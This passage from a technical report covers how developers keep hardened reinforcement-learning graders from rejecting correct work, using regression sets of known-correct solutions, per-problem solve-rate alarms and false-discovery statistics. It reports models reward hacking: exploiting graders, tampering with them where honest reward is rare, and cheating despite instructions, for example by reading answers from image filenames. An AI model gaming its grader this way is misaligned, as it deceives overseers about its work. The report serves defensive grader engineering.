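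If a patch blocks an exploit by rejecting a form that honest answers also use, the test will show the rejection. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how many honest rollouts use the form, so the decision again requires knowing how often the model itself uses it.

### Answers that nobody thought to generate

The test can find only the failures its author thought to look for. It is weakest on answers written in words, because simple transformations generate few of them. Such answers were the most common cause of false negatives in the audit by Xu and colleagues.

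*Scientific Agents* (2026) shows how this can make a stricter grader look safe. The researchers wrote grading rules for a set of biology problems and tested them on correct answers phrased in several ways. They also tried three stricter rules, which rejected answers that contained a negation, offered alternatives, or ran over 15 words. With all three, the grader rejected 31 adversarial answers and accepted 16 of 17 correct ones. It rejected the other correct answer because it read only the first number, a fault the stricter rules had not caused.

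In this test, the stricter rules seem to have rejected no additional correct answers. But they reject every answer containing a negation, so a correct answer such as "the gene is not expressed" would fail. None of the 16 answers that passed can have contained a negation. The result shows that the new rules accept short, direct answers, which was predictable without a test.

A clean result also establishes less when it rests on few cases. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tested a model-based grader on constructed answers to problems from two mathematics benchmarks, AIME and MATH-500. The grader accepted every correct answer, including 30 with trailing punctuation, and its only errors were accepting three empty answers. But the MATH-500 cases included only 18 changes of notation or whitespace. Even if those 18 were a random sample of such changes, the grader could still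 reject up to 15% of correct answers with such changes.

It is harder to be sure that more varied rewrites are correct. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, produced equivalent forms of answers in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science. Five language models screened the results, and at least two human experts judged each item selected for annotation, with a third if they disagreed. GPT-5 scored below 50% on the rewritten mathematics and physics answers. This score is a poor guide to its accuracy on ordinary answers, because the researchers favoured items on which the models disagreed. It does show that a grader that handles full stops correctly can still fail on a factorised formula. Because these labels depend on expert judgment, a rejection is no longer a false negative by construction.

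Rewriting ordinary language often introduces errors. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports a manual check of 967 apparent faults that such tests had found in language models. Only 62% were real, and the most common cause of false alarms was a faulty rewrite of the input. An auditor who asks a language model to paraphrase reference answers should expect some faulty paraphrases too, and will need people to check at least the ones the grader rejects.

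### Programs and agent tasks

For programs, the rewrites that are sure to preserve correctness mostly reveal little about the grader. Renaming a local variable doesn't change what a program does, so it rarely affects the result of a test suite that runs the program. Changes that do make tests fail, such as a different function name or output type, also make it debatable whether the new program is equivalent to the original.

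*Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a task in which a user had reported that a program's help text left out one of its options. A model judge added the option to the text that the function `usage()` prints, and reported that the help then displayed it. The test suite still gave a reward of zero because it required `usage()` to return the text instead of printing it. The two versions are equivalent for someone reading the help, but not for another program that calls the function. The user's report mentioned only the help text, so rejecting the repair looks unfair, but reaching that verdict took an argument about what the task required.

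In some cases, a formal proof can establish that an answer is correct. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) compares formal specifications of programs by searching for a proof that they are equivalent, and notes that a failed search does not prove them different. An auditor could test a grader on the pairs that have proofs, but the test would favour differences that are easy to prove harmless. When an agent books a flight or repairs a large program, there is usually no such proof, so the developer can instead store complete solutions that someone has already checked.

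## Rerunning known-correct solutions after each patch

A regression set is a stored collection of solutions labelled correct. Programmers rerun old tests after changing a program to catch anything the change broke, and a grader's developer can do the same by regrading the whole set after each patch. If the patched grader rejects a solution that the old one accepted, either the patch has produced a false negative or the label is wrong, and someone can find out which by reading the solution. Labelling the set is mostly a one-time job, whereas an audit of newly rejected rollouts needs fresh reading after every patch.

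### Starting with the reference solution

The smallest regression set contains only the reference solution. It is worth running because patches written by language models often fail even this check. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (June 2026), Shreshth Rajan had a language model write extra tests for 11 programming tasks whose test suites were too weak. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected the reference solution.

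Many of these tests were broken. Rajan describes six in detail. One imported a class incorrectly and another passed the same argument twice, so neither could run properly. Others expected the opposite of the correct behaviour, such as a function for encoding HTML characters decoding them instead. A model judge had read and approved all six. Rajan would have counted 10 of the 11 tasks as repaired based on the judge alone. The number fell to 3 when each test also had to accept the reference solution, then rose to 9 when the model could try again after a failure.

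The 61.9% is a rough figure for how often models write such tests. The 105 tests cover only 11 tasks, and because each failure led to another attempt, the tasks that gave the model most trouble contributed more tests than the others. (Rajan also gives 65 of 105 as the result of rechecking an earlier run, but that run produced only 87 tests, so the figure must belong to the later one.)

### What the reference solution misses

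A patched grader can accept the reference solution and still reject almost every other solution, as happened when the KernelBench patches blocked a standard PyTorch function that the reference solution never used. In their study, also from June 2026, Zhong and colleagues collected 49 honest attempts by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50 by Claude Opus 4.7 at one task, multiplying square matrices. They scored the same stored programs with successive versions of the grader, so any change in the pass rate came from the grader.

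| Version of the grader | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 90% |
| Iteration 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 8 | 0% | 0% |
| Iteration 11 | 94% | 22% |
| Iteration 13 (final) | 0% | 0% |
| Final, with two defences relaxed | 98% | 92% |

The brief recovery at iteration 11 shows that a simple check would have prevented the damage. The researchers were hardening 100 tasks at once and sharing patches between them. At iteration 11, the patching model imported patches from other tasks, then tested a small program that used the standard function. When the grader rejected the program, the model narrowed the defence that caused the rejection. In the next two rounds, it imported the broad version again from tasks where no one had made this check. Storing the small program and rerunning it after each patch would have exposed the problem immediately.

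One extra program would not have been enough. A second defence ran each measured calculation in a new thread. Gemini's programs mostly relied on PyTorch's shared connection to Nvidia's matrix library, and that connection still worked. Many of Opus's programs opened their own connection, which became invalid when the next thread started. The original grader had accepted 45 of the 50 Opus programs, but the version from iteration 11 accepted only 11. Rerunning two of those 45 programs, chosen at random, would have had at least a 94% chance of revealing the fault.

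KernelBench is an extreme case, but tests that accept the reference solution commonly reject other correct work. *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang et al., 2026) had coding agents write test suites for 619 programming tasks, then ran the suites on 27,749 correct solutions from various agents, about 45 per task. The usual check on a suite is that it rejects the faulty program and accepts the reference solution. Claude Opus 5's suites passed this check on 68% of the tasks but accepted every correct solution on only 31%. So on at least 37% of the tasks, the suite passed the check but rejected at least one correct solution, which is more than half of the tasks where it passed.

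The test suites that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote passed the usual check on 59% of tasks and accepted 50% of correct solutions on average. One suite was for a task on the web server Caddy, where a setting had to support several network addresses. The suite also required an error if the setting was empty, though neither the task description nor the official tests included this requirement. It accepted the reference solution but only 49% of correct solutions.

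These rates are probably higher than a developer should expect from a typical patch. The agents wrote whole suites from scratch. Lu and colleagues had removed tasks on which the usual check was easy to pass, and they counted a suite that crashed or gave no stable verdict as failing to accept the solution.

### Building the set

A regression set is better when it includes solutions from other people or models as well as the reference solution. In an October 2026 study, Zeng and colleagues built a set for each task from weaker models' earlier runs and any usable reference solution. They replayed each run and kept it only if it still passed and a legitimacy check found no cheating.

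The legitimacy check matters because the rollouts a grader accepted include its false positives. If a developer stores an exploit as correct, every patch that closes the loophole will wrongly fail the regression set. A model judge can do the initial sorting, but it is worth having people read the solutions that go into the set, since the developer will rely on these labels for every later patch.

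The stored solutions should also differ in ways that matter to a grader. Lu and colleagues drew theirs from many models and agent programs, removed duplicates and near-duplicates within each task, and selected a varied subset of the rest. A second program that differs from the first only in its variable names adds almost nothing to the test. On KernelBench, the important differences were how a program loaded its code and whether it opened its own connection to the matrix library. A developer who knows which functions a patch restricts can search the accepted rollouts for honest uses of them.

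If a task has few accepted rollouts, a model can generate variants of the reference solution. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao et al., 2026) did this while strengthening the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Three language models voted on whether each variant was equivalent to the reference, and another model relaxed any test that rejected an equivalent one. These votes are weaker evidence than human review, because the three models may share a mistake, and the variants probably stay close to the reference.

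The automatic steps do not seem to have been enough. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that when Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks, they found 53 with new tests tied to particular behaviour of the reference solution. They revised or removed those tests before their main evaluation. As with the counts of faulty tasks in human reviews, we can't infer from this count what share of correct solutions the tests would have rejected.

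For short mathematical answers, the equivalent rewrites described in the previous section can go into the set too.

What a developer needs to store depends on what the patches will change. If a patch changes only the checking code, regrading the submitted work is enough, as on KernelBench. If it changes the software environment or the files that reach the grader, the developer has to replay the recorded commands to see whether they still produce a passing result. Zeng and colleagues stored their solutions in a form that allowed this.

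It also helps to keep a separate collection of known exploits, labelled incorrect, and rerun them after relaxing a defence to check whether an old loophole has reopened. Zhong and colleagues did this with stored attacks when they relaxed the two defences on KernelBench.

Because some verdicts vary from run to run, the developer should run every stored solution several times on the old grader and repair or set aside any whose verdict changes. Otherwise random failures will block good patches. If each of 100 stored solutions has a 1% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the patch, a harmless patch has a 63% chance of at least one failure.

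### Blocking patches that fail

Zeng and colleagues made the regression set one of three conditions for accepting a patch. In their procedure, one agent attacked the grader, another wrote a patch to stop the attack, and each patch then had to pass the following checks:

- A model reviewed the patch for changes to what the task required.
- The patched grader had to accept every available stored solution.
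- A model that had seen neither the reference solution nor the grader's code had to solve the task afresh.

If a patch failed any of these, the patching agent received the reasons and could revise it. Otherwise the patch took effect and the attacks resumed, for up to 15 rounds.

The researchers tested the procedure on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Claude Opus 5 attempted each task three times, with instructions to solve it legitimately. The researchers also repeated the hardening without some of the checks.

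| Grader | Ordinary attempts that passed |
|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% |
| Hardened with all three checks | 91.2% |
| Hardened without stored solutions | 87.6% |
| Hardened without the fresh attempt | 91.5% |
| Hardened without patch review | 93.5% |
| Hardened without any of the checks | 71.2% |

Dropping all the checks worsened the result by about 60 of the 306 attempts, far more than chance would explain. The evidence for the stored solutions alone is weaker. Leaving out only those worsened the result by 3.6 points, or 11 attempts, and chance would typically move that difference by about 2.5 points in either direction. Each row also comes from a single hardening run, and another run might have produced quite different patches.

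Unlike on KernelBench, rejecting honest work may have added some protection here. Opus attackers who could read the grader's code succeeded in 57.5% of attempts when the researchers had used no checks, compared with 63.1% when they had used all three. That 5.6-point difference is small compared with the 20 points lost in ordinary attempts. When the researchers had left out only the stored solutions, the attackers succeeded in 65.7% of attempts, so losing honest work in that case gave no protection against them.

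Even with all three checks, small losses may have accumulated. Opus passed 94.4% of ordinary attempts after the researchers had moved the grader into a separate sandbox but before the first patch. Its pass rate fell to 92.8% after two rounds, 91.8% after five, 91.5% after ten and 91.2% after fifteen. Each drop could easily be chance, but the decline is what we would expect if most patches were harmless and a few caused the grader to reject a little honest work.

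The checks worked less well on SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, of which the study used 155.

| Model making ordinary attempts | Original grader | Hardened grader | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.2% | 90.3% | −3.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.3% | 90.3% | −5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.5% | 84.5% | −8.0 |

Gemini's loss is nearly four times the typical chance variation. One possible reason is that GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model from the same family as Sol, wrote the patches and made the fresh attempts that tested them. If models from one family tend to solve tasks in similar ways, those attempts would protect Sol's solutions better than Gemini's. The results fit this explanation, but three models are too few to establish it. A developer can guard against this by testing patches on solutions from several model families, including solutions from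 the model in training.

The June study also used Terminal Bench, with 77 tasks. The only check on each patch was a fresh attempt by Gemini 3 Flash, with no stored solutions to rerun. Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate on ordinary attempts fell from 76.1% to 65.2%. Some of the loss may have come from sharing patches between tasks. Without sharing, the pass rate fell to 72.6%, from a baseline of 79.2% that pooled several runs, but attacks succeeded more often than with sharing. The loss was larger than in the October study, which is consistent with stored solutions helping but doesn't prove it, because the two studies used different models, tasks and patching procedures.

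The hardening itself was cheap in October. Zeng and colleagues estimate that model calls on Terminal Bench cost about $1.45 per task with all the checks and $0.95 without the stored solutions, though these estimates omit some calls. The version with no checks cost more, at $2.08.

### When a lower pass rate includes blocked cheating

All of these pass rates count any attempt that earned the reward, honest or not. A model may cheat even when it is instructed to solve the task legitimately, so the pass rate, like average reward, may fall partly because the patch blocked cheating.

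Zhong and colleagues checked for this on Terminal Bench. They had a model judge read the ordinary attempts and excluded the passes it considered illegitimate. With those passes excluded, the pass rate still fell from 75.2% to 64.8%, almost the same drop as before. The judge flagged only five attempts, and when the researchers read them, they found one mistake and four borderline cases. Blocked cheating therefore explains very little of the drop, unless the judge missed many cheats.

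Zeng and colleagues report no such check on ordinary attempts. Luna had fooled the graders of all 102 tasks, so an ordinary solver had opportunities to cheat too. Part of the fall from 93.1% to 91.2% could be cheating that the patched graders stopped. The true loss of honest work could also be larger than this fall, if the ordinary solver found new ways to cheat after the patches.

New attempts add another source of variation, because a model that solved a task yesterday may fail it today. A regression set avoids both difficulties because the developer grades the same solutions before and after the patch, and someone has already checked that they are honest. If the patched grader rejects a solution it used to accept, the patch has made it reject correct work, provided the solution was labeled correctly and the grader's verdict on it is stable.

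### A patch that passed eleven replays

One Terminal Bench task asks for a command-line program that classifies images. An attack had passed the tests by looking up answers from the image filenames. The patch added checks on the image content and shortened the list of files the grader would receive. All 11 stored solutions passed.

A model then solved the task from scratch with a program that depended on a second file. The program failed in the grader's sandbox because the new list did not include that file. The patching agent added the file to the list and kept the checks on image content. The 11 stored solutions passed again, and so did another fresh attempt.

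The final patch may still be too strict. It allows the one extra file by name. Unless the task specifies that name, an equally good solution that names its helper file differently would presumably fail.

Eleven passes are weak evidence that a patch is harmless. By the same reasoning as for an audit that finds no correct work, they show with 95% confidence only that the patch rejects less than about 24% of honest solutions to the task. (This comes from solving (1 − r)¹¹ = 5% for r, the rejected share. The 3/n shortcut gives 27%, because it is less exact for small samples.)

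The next table shows how likely a set of stored solutions is to expose an over-strict patch, assuming the set is a random sample of honest solutions.

| Share of honest solutions the patch rejects | 1 stored solution | 11 stored solutions | 45 stored solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 43% | 90% |
| 10% | 10% | 69% | 99% |
| 25% | 25% | 96% | over 99.9% |

Rerunning 11 known-correct solutions will usually catch a patch that rejects 25% of correct work, but is more likely than not to miss one that rejects 5%. Rerunning 45, about the number Lu and colleagues had per task, would catch 90% of patches that reject 5%.

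When many tasks share a grader, the developer can combine their results. With 11 stored solutions for each of 100 tasks and no failures, the bound is 0.3% if the 1,100 results are independent. It is 3% if the grader always treats all the solutions to a task alike, because the set then contains only 100 independent tests. The correct bound will usually be between these two figures.

The assumption of random sampling is optimistic in practice. Zeng and colleagues' stored solutions came mostly from weaker models, and the original grader had accepted all of them. The patching agent also saw some of them while it worked, and after a rejection it learned which ones had failed. A patch that an agent has revised until it passes 11 known solutions may do worse on a twelfth. The researchers warned the agent in its instructions that a patch that admits only the examples "has not preserved the task".

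A developer can test for this by hiding some of the known-correct solutions from whoever writes the patches, whether a person or a model. Only the hidden solutions support a bound like the 24% above. If a hidden solution fails and the developer uses it to revise the patch, that solution should move to the visible set and a new hidden one should replace it.

The fresh attempt partly substitutes for a hidden set, since it produces a solution that the patching agent has not seen. But it provides only one solution per patch, usually from a single model. A failed fresh attempt is also ambiguous, because the model may have got the task wrong, whereas a stored solution has already been checked.

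### Keeping the labels correct

If a patched grader rejects a stored solution, either the patch or the label marking the solution as correct may be wrong. The solution may have used the exploit that the patch blocks, and the original legitimacy check may have missed it. Someone, preferably not the patch's author, has to read the solution and decide whether to change the patch or the label. The author has a reason to prefer changing the label. The developer should also record why a label changed, so that later reviewers can reverse a poor decision.

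*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repair security flaws, used panels of model judges to inspect submitted repairs. Its developers read the cases where the panel and the grader disagreed, and found errors on both sides. In some cases, they added tests to catch incomplete repairs. In others, the grader's checks depended on a repair having the same structure as the reference solution, so they replaced those checks with tests of behaviour. Where the judges were wrong, they corrected the judges' instructions.

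Labels can also go out of date when a task changes. In one sequence of tasks in the programming benchmark *Multi-step SWE*, an agent writes a Lua interpreter and updates it for each new version of the language. Lua 5.3 changed the results of some numerical operations, so an interpreter that was correct for 5.2 may be wrong for 5.3. Each label should therefore include the version of the task it applies to, and anyone who edits a task description should recheck the stored solutions to that task.

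Developers can also change their policy on what earns a reward. The *CWE-bench* graders reject memorised solutions, including the repair that the software's maintainers published, even though that repair may fully fix the flaw. A regression set for such a grader needs to label that repair as an expected rejection and give the reason. Otherwise, the repair will block every patch that enforces the policy.

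### Adding to the set

A set built only from accepted rollouts cannot reveal false negatives that the grader already had. Lu and colleagues' collection has this limitation because they labelled a solution correct if it passed the official tests. A correct solution that those tests reject is labelled incorrect, so a test suite that accepts it appears to be wrong.

Audits of rejected rollouts fill this gap. When reviewers confirm that the grader has rejected correct work, the developer should add the rollout to the set, repair the grader, and check that the rollout now passes. Rerunning the set will then expose any later patch that brings the fault back. Reason codes from a human review can help the developer choose what to add. Ten rejections over the same rounding error need only one or two examples in the set, but an unusual rejection may be the only example of its kind.

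A rollout should not enter the known-correct set merely because a looser grader accepts it. In an experiment described in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), researchers relaxed tests that seemed too strict and regraded stored solutions that had failed. They point out that a weaker test passes more solutions whether or not the original was too strict. The solutions that now pass are good candidates for human review, but some may be wrong in ways the relaxed test no longer checks. A single change may also let several solutions to one task pass, so they are not independent evidence that the change was right.

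The hardening process can also produce new honest solutions. Zeng and colleagues added successful fresh attempts to the set when they could replay them. On one SETA task, repairing a program that manages other processes, the set grew from 13 to 16 solutions over four accepted patches. A developer who does this during training should periodically add solutions from the current model, because it may have learned approaches that no earlier model used. These additions need the same check for cheating as the original solutions.

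As the set grows, the share that a grader rejects becomes less useful as an estimate of its false-negative rate. Confirmed false rejections are difficult cases by selection, so a grader that rejects 5% of them might reject a far smaller share of ordinary correct rollouts. The developer should mark which solutions were drawn at random and which were chosen because they had caused trouble. Rejecting any of them can be grounds for blocking a patch, but only the random draws can help estimate how much correct work the patched grader would reject.

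## Watching per-problem solve rates after a grader change

A regression set tests a patched grader only on solutions already collected. Once training resumes, the model produces new, unlabelled solutions, which a developer can roughly check by comparing each problem's solve rate in the training log before and after the patch. If the patched grader rejects correct work on a problem, that problem's solve rate falls, so the developer can send the problems with the sharpest drops to a reviewer.

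This works only if the log records which version of the grader produced each reward. The date or training step is not a reliable substitute, because a long rollout can start before a patch and reach the grader after it. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from Reflection, describes a training run in which the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but about one training step in five included a rollout that had taken more than six hours. The model also changes during long rollouts, so the developers recorded which model version produced each token.

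The log should also record why a rollout received no reward for correctness. During the Beam run, a model judge looked for cheating in rollouts that had passed their tests, and the developers updated its instructions as the model being trained found new exploits. Each update in effect changed the grader. A rollout that the judge flagged received the same reward as a failed attempt of equal length, so the reward alone could not distinguish the two. Rollouts that used up their token budget also received no reward for correctness, so a smaller budget can lower solve rates even when the grader hasn't changed.

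### Old rollouts and new ones

The cleanest way to compare solve rates before and after a grader change is to regrade stored rollouts, as in an audit of newly rejected work, and recalculate each problem's rate. If the grader is deterministic, any difference must come from the grader change.

Xin scored 24,998 stored groups of eight rollouts with four graders, ranging from an exact text match to a lenient grader that could handle fractions, percentages and reordered sets. Replacing the lenient grader with the exact match lowered the mean reward from 0.263 to 0.247 and raised the share of groups whose rollouts all received the same reward from 64.8% to 67.0%, an increase of about 550 groups. In most of these, presumably, the lenient grader accepted a few rollouts and the exact match accepted none, so a fall of only 1.6 points in the mean reward probably included the loss of all reward on hundreds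 of problems.

Stored rollouts can't show how the grader will treat approaches that the model has yet to learn, so the developer needs to watch new rollouts as well. But comparing new rollouts with old ones mixes the effect of the patch with changes in the model. Suppose the old grader accepted 48 of 64 stored rollouts of one problem (75%), and the patched grader accepts 40 of them (62.5%). Some days later the model has improved, and the patched grader accepts 45 of 64 new rollouts (70%). The solve rate appears to have dropped by five points, which could easily be chance. Regrading the stored rollouts shows that the patched grader rejects one in six of those that used to pass.

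A change in the model can also lower a solve rate, even if the grader stays the same. Xin cites a finding that rule-based graders reject more correct work from stronger models, because these write correct answers in more varied forms. To separate the two causes, the developer can run both the old and patched graders on new rollouts for a while after the patch, using only the patched grader's verdicts for training. Any difference between the two solve rates then comes from the graders. This doubles the amount of grading, which hardly matters for an answer checker but may take too long with a slow test suite. In that case, the developer can compare the graders on a random sample of rollouts.

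### False alarms in groups of eight

When the rollouts are new, a solve rate can also fall by chance. If a problem's true solve rate is p and its rollouts are independent, the grader accepts none of eight with probability (1 − p)⁸. The last column of the table shows how many groups in a row must fail completely before chance is an unlikely explanation.

| True solve rate | Chance that all eight fail | Groups needed to reduce that chance to about 1 in 10,000 |
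|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.0015% | 1 |
| 50% | 0.4% | 2 |
| 25% | 10% | 4 |
| 12.5% | 34% | 9 |
| 5% | 66% | 23 |

A problem with a true solve rate of 75% drops to zero by chance about 1.5 times in 100,000, so a single failed group is good evidence that something has changed. A problem with a true solve rate of 25% drops to zero by chance 10% of the time. With 10,000 problems at 25%, an alarm for any group that drops to zero would produce about 1,000 false alarms in one pass through the data.

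Each problem needs its own baseline solve rate. The mean reward in Xin's data was about 0.26, and if every problem had that solve rate, only about 9% of groups would have the same reward for every rollout. The actual figure was 65%. Xin notes that ordinary differences in difficulty could explain the gap, since the model almost always solves some problems and almost never solves others. An alarm based on the average solve rate would go off constantly for the hard problems.

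The baseline is also uncertain. Suppose the grader accepted two of eight rollouts before the patch and none of eight after it. If nothing had changed, both successes would still fall in the earlier group 23% of the time, so an alarm based on those 16 rollouts could not be convincing. (This is Fisher's exact test, which takes the total number of successes as given and calculates how likely such an uneven split is.)

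Pooling rollouts from several training steps helps both before and after the patch. If the grader accepted 8 of 32 rollouts before the patch and none of 32 after it, the chance of such a split is 0.24%. With a longer baseline of 24 successes in 96 rollouts, the chance falls to 0.04%. The table's figure of 1 in 10,000 is lower still because it assumes the developer knows the true solve rate exactly.

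Very hard problems may never have enough rollouts to pool. Beam's developers report more than 100 million rollouts and a pool of nearly a million tasks, or roughly 100 rollouts per task over the whole run. A problem with a 5% solve rate would need more than 180 rollouts after the patch alone. The model also keeps changing while the rollouts accumulate, so pooling over a long period again makes it hard to separate the effect of the model's changes from the effect of the grader's.

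Pooling related problems, such as those sharing a test template or a form of answer, is often better because a faulty patch tends to affect them together. If 50 problems share a template, and each has a 25% solve rate and one group of eight rollouts, the grader should accept about 100 of the 400 rollouts, and chance would typically move that number by about 9. If the grader accepts only 60, the developer has good reason to check the template, even though no single problem's results would justify an alarm.

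### Controlling false discoveries

Even a sound test produces many false alarms when a developer applies it to thousands of problems. Suppose a patch breaks 50 of 10,000 problems, and the developer flags every drop with a p-value below 0.01, meaning that a drop at least that large would have less than a 1% chance of occurring if nothing had changed. If the test catches 40 of the broken problems, it will also flag about 100 that the patch didn't break, so the reviewer will spend most of their time on false alarms.

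A method that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995 limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged problems. The developer ranks the problems from the smallest p-value to the largest, then finds the last one that satisfies

p-value ≤ (rank / number of problems) × accepted share of false alarms

and flags that problem and all those ranked above it. With 10,000 problems and an accepted share of 10%, the problem at rank 45 needs a p-value of 0.00045 or less. If the list ends there, about four or five of the 45 flagged problems should be false alarms. A fall from 24 successes in 96 to none in 32 would just qualify for this list, while a fall from 8 in 32 to none in 32 would not.

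The guarantee covers only false alarms that arise by chance. If the model has become worse at geometry, the method will correctly flag many geometry problems whose solve rates have fallen, even though the patch didn't cause the drop. Running the old and new graders on some of the flagged problems' new rollouts would quickly show whether the patch was responsible.

### Why hard problems are the difficult case

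Some graders reject correct work most often on hard problems, where solve-rate alarms are weakest. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen language models answered questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, 64 times each. The researchers sorted the questions into four equal groups by difficulty, measured by how often the models got them right. They then sampled 5,000 correct responses from each group and examined the verdicts of GPT-4o, which had no reference answers. As mentioned earlier, Gupta and Joshi report that this grader rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter and 0.6% in the easiest.

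Zhou and colleagues found that graders without reference answers tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When the grader's own answer is wrong, it rejects a correct response. Another model attributed 39.1% of GPT-4o's false negatives on hard problems to such mistakes. Some of the rest may not have been errors, because the researchers counted any response with the right final answer as correct. GPT-4o was told to identify any mistakes, so it may have rejected right answers reached through flawed reasoning, which are probably more common on hard problems.

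The difference between hard and easy problems could be much smaller for an answer checker, which has a reference and doesn't need to solve the problem. Gupta and Joshi also note that the result comes from outside reinforcement learning. The result probably applies to newer model judges that work without references, since two models that reasoned at length before giving a verdict also recognised correct work more reliably on easier problems.

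When false negatives concentrate on hard problems, detecting them from solve rates takes many rollouts. Suppose a grader accepts all correct work before a patch and rejects 49% of it afterward. On an easy problem, which the model gets right 90% of the time, the solve rate falls to 46%. About two groups of eight rollouts before the patch and two after it would give an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% significance level. On a hard problem, which the model gets right 25% of the time, the solve rate falls to about 13%, and the same chance of detection would require about twenty groups before the patch and twenty after it.

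A developer can keep some easy problems in the log as a quick test of each patch. Anthropic similarly recommends keeping a set of evaluation tasks that an agent nearly always passes, so that any decline signals a fault. Training pools tend to lose such problems, because the model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts that all succeed. Beam's developers, for example, removed programming tasks that a reference model solved reliably. A developer could keep logging a few hundred of these problems without training on them, although they would not reveal a fault that affects only hard problems.

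### When the drop is a blocked exploit

Like the average reward, a solve rate also falls when a patch works as intended. If the model had been passing a problem only by cheating, an effective patch lowers that problem's solve rate to zero.

A drop in solve rate after a patch is especially likely to come from a blocked exploit when the problem is hard. Gupta and Joshi report that when a model can tamper with its grader, it learns to do so most readily where honest work rarely earns reward. The sharpest drops may therefore be mostly on problems where the patch blocked an exploit. A reviewer can use the alarm to choose which problems to check, but someone still has to read the newly rejected rollouts.

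Stored solutions that are known to be correct can settle some cases sooner. If the patched grader accepts several of them for the problem, a blocked exploit becomes the more likely explanation. A hard problem may have none, in which case the developer will have to get honest attempts from a stronger model.

### What averages and filters conceal

Solve rates on individual problems can collapse while the mean reward barely changes. Suppose 1,000 problems have an average solve rate of 50%, and a grader patch takes 20 of them from 50% to zero. The average falls only to 49%, and a small improvement on other problems will hide the loss. The model no longer receives any reward for learning whatever those 20 problems had in common.

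Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which the average success rate did not reveal losses of this kind, though no patch was involved. The study used the model's own majority answer as the reference. Across three models, 21.6% of problems were lost during training and only 0.7% were newly learned, while the average success rate stayed flat or rose. Partly for this reason, they recommend that researchers report results for each problem and category.

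Some training methods also remove evidence by filtering rollouts. A common one, DAPO, drops every group in which all the rewards are identical. Solve rates calculated after this step are too high for problems with a true solve rate below 50% and too low for those above it. In groups of eight, a true rate of 75% appears as about 72%, but the distortion can be much larger on hard problems. Suppose a patch lowers a problem's solve rate from 25% to 5%. The rate among the remaining groups appears to fall from 28% to 15%, because each of those groups contains at least one success. If the solve rate falls to zero, all of the problem's groups are dropped, and the average over the remaining groups may even rise because the problem no longer pulls it down. The developer should therefore record every group before filtering.

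A similar loss can happen when developers choose which tasks to keep. Beam's developers discarded command-line tasks that a strong model failed to solve in a fixed number of attempts, though they acknowledged that repeated failure doesn't prove a task is impossible or badly specified. This is a reasonable way to save computing time, but if a patch broke a discarded task, the same fault may be rejecting some of the correct work on tasks that were kept. Counting the discarded tasks by source and grader version would show whether many were dropped after the same patch.

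### Problems that no rollout solves

A developer can examine problems with a solve rate of zero without comparing them to an earlier period. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that when a frontier model never passes a task in many trials, such as 100, the task is usually broken. It gives the example of a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests look for it in one place. OpenAI likewise used repeated failure to choose which SWE-bench Verified tasks to re-examine, and judged more than half of those it re-examined faulty.

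Anthropic's remark is about evaluation tasks, and it applies less well to a model in training, which may be given many problems that are too hard for it. A sound problem with a true solve rate of 1% still has a 37% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts. If a pool contains 30 broken problems and 100 sound ones with a solve rate of 1%, about 67 problems will show no success, and fewer than half of those will be broken. With only 10 such sound problems, nearly nine in ten of the problems with no success would be broken. Zero successes are therefore stronger evidence of a broken problem when few of the sound problems are very hard for the model.

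A group with no successes can also result from faults outside the grader. Beam's developers list several reasons a task may seem harder than it is, including an inaccessible website, overly strict time or memory limits, and bugs in prompt formatting. They used model judges to investigate programming groups with no successes. Such judges can help with problems that were already failing before a patch, where comparing solve rates would show no change.

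The developers also looked for inconsistent grades on identical or very similar code changes. If two submissions are identical and only one passes, the grader or its environment must be unreliable. If they differ slightly, a reviewer can check whether the difference matters. A single group of eight rollouts can often reveal an unreliable grader. If four of them submit the same correct code and a test accepts it only 80% of the time, there is a 59% chance that their grades will differ. But if the grader always rejects that code, the grades agree and this check finds nothing.

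Comparing solve rates between models can expose faults that the grader applies consistently. For mathematics and science, Beam's developers removed questions on which a strong model did worse than a weak one, because their reference answers were more likely to be wrong. Anthropic mentions a similar reversal in some of METR's tasks, in which the model was told to reach a certain score but the grader required a higher one. Models that stopped at the stated target failed, so models that ignored it did better. A patch that changed "at least" to "more than" in a grader would create the same fault, and a sudden drop in the more obedient model's solve rate would be a useful clue.

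The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes what these judges looked for but doesn't give the number of groups they examined that had grading faults, or how often the judges were right. The survey by Gupta and Joshi describes no test of solve-rate alarms either. A developer can test an alarm on their own log by choosing problems at random, changing a share of those problems' accepted verdicts to rejections from a certain date onward, and counting how many of the problems the alarm flags. Running the alarm on the unaltered log, over a period when nobody changed the grader, shows how many false alarms to expect.

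## Training experiments on what false negatives cost

A developer can't tell from an estimated false-negative rate alone how much the errors will harm the trained model. Researchers have studied this harm by adding known kinds of errors to a reliable grader, or by correcting a real grader's errors and training again. The harm depends on how many correct rollouts the grader rejects and on which ones.

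### How random errors weaken the learning signal

Suppose a grader errs at random, so that its chance of misjudging a rollout depends only on whether the rollout is correct. A correct rollout then earns an average reward of 1 minus the false-negative rate, and an incorrect one earns an average equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between them is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

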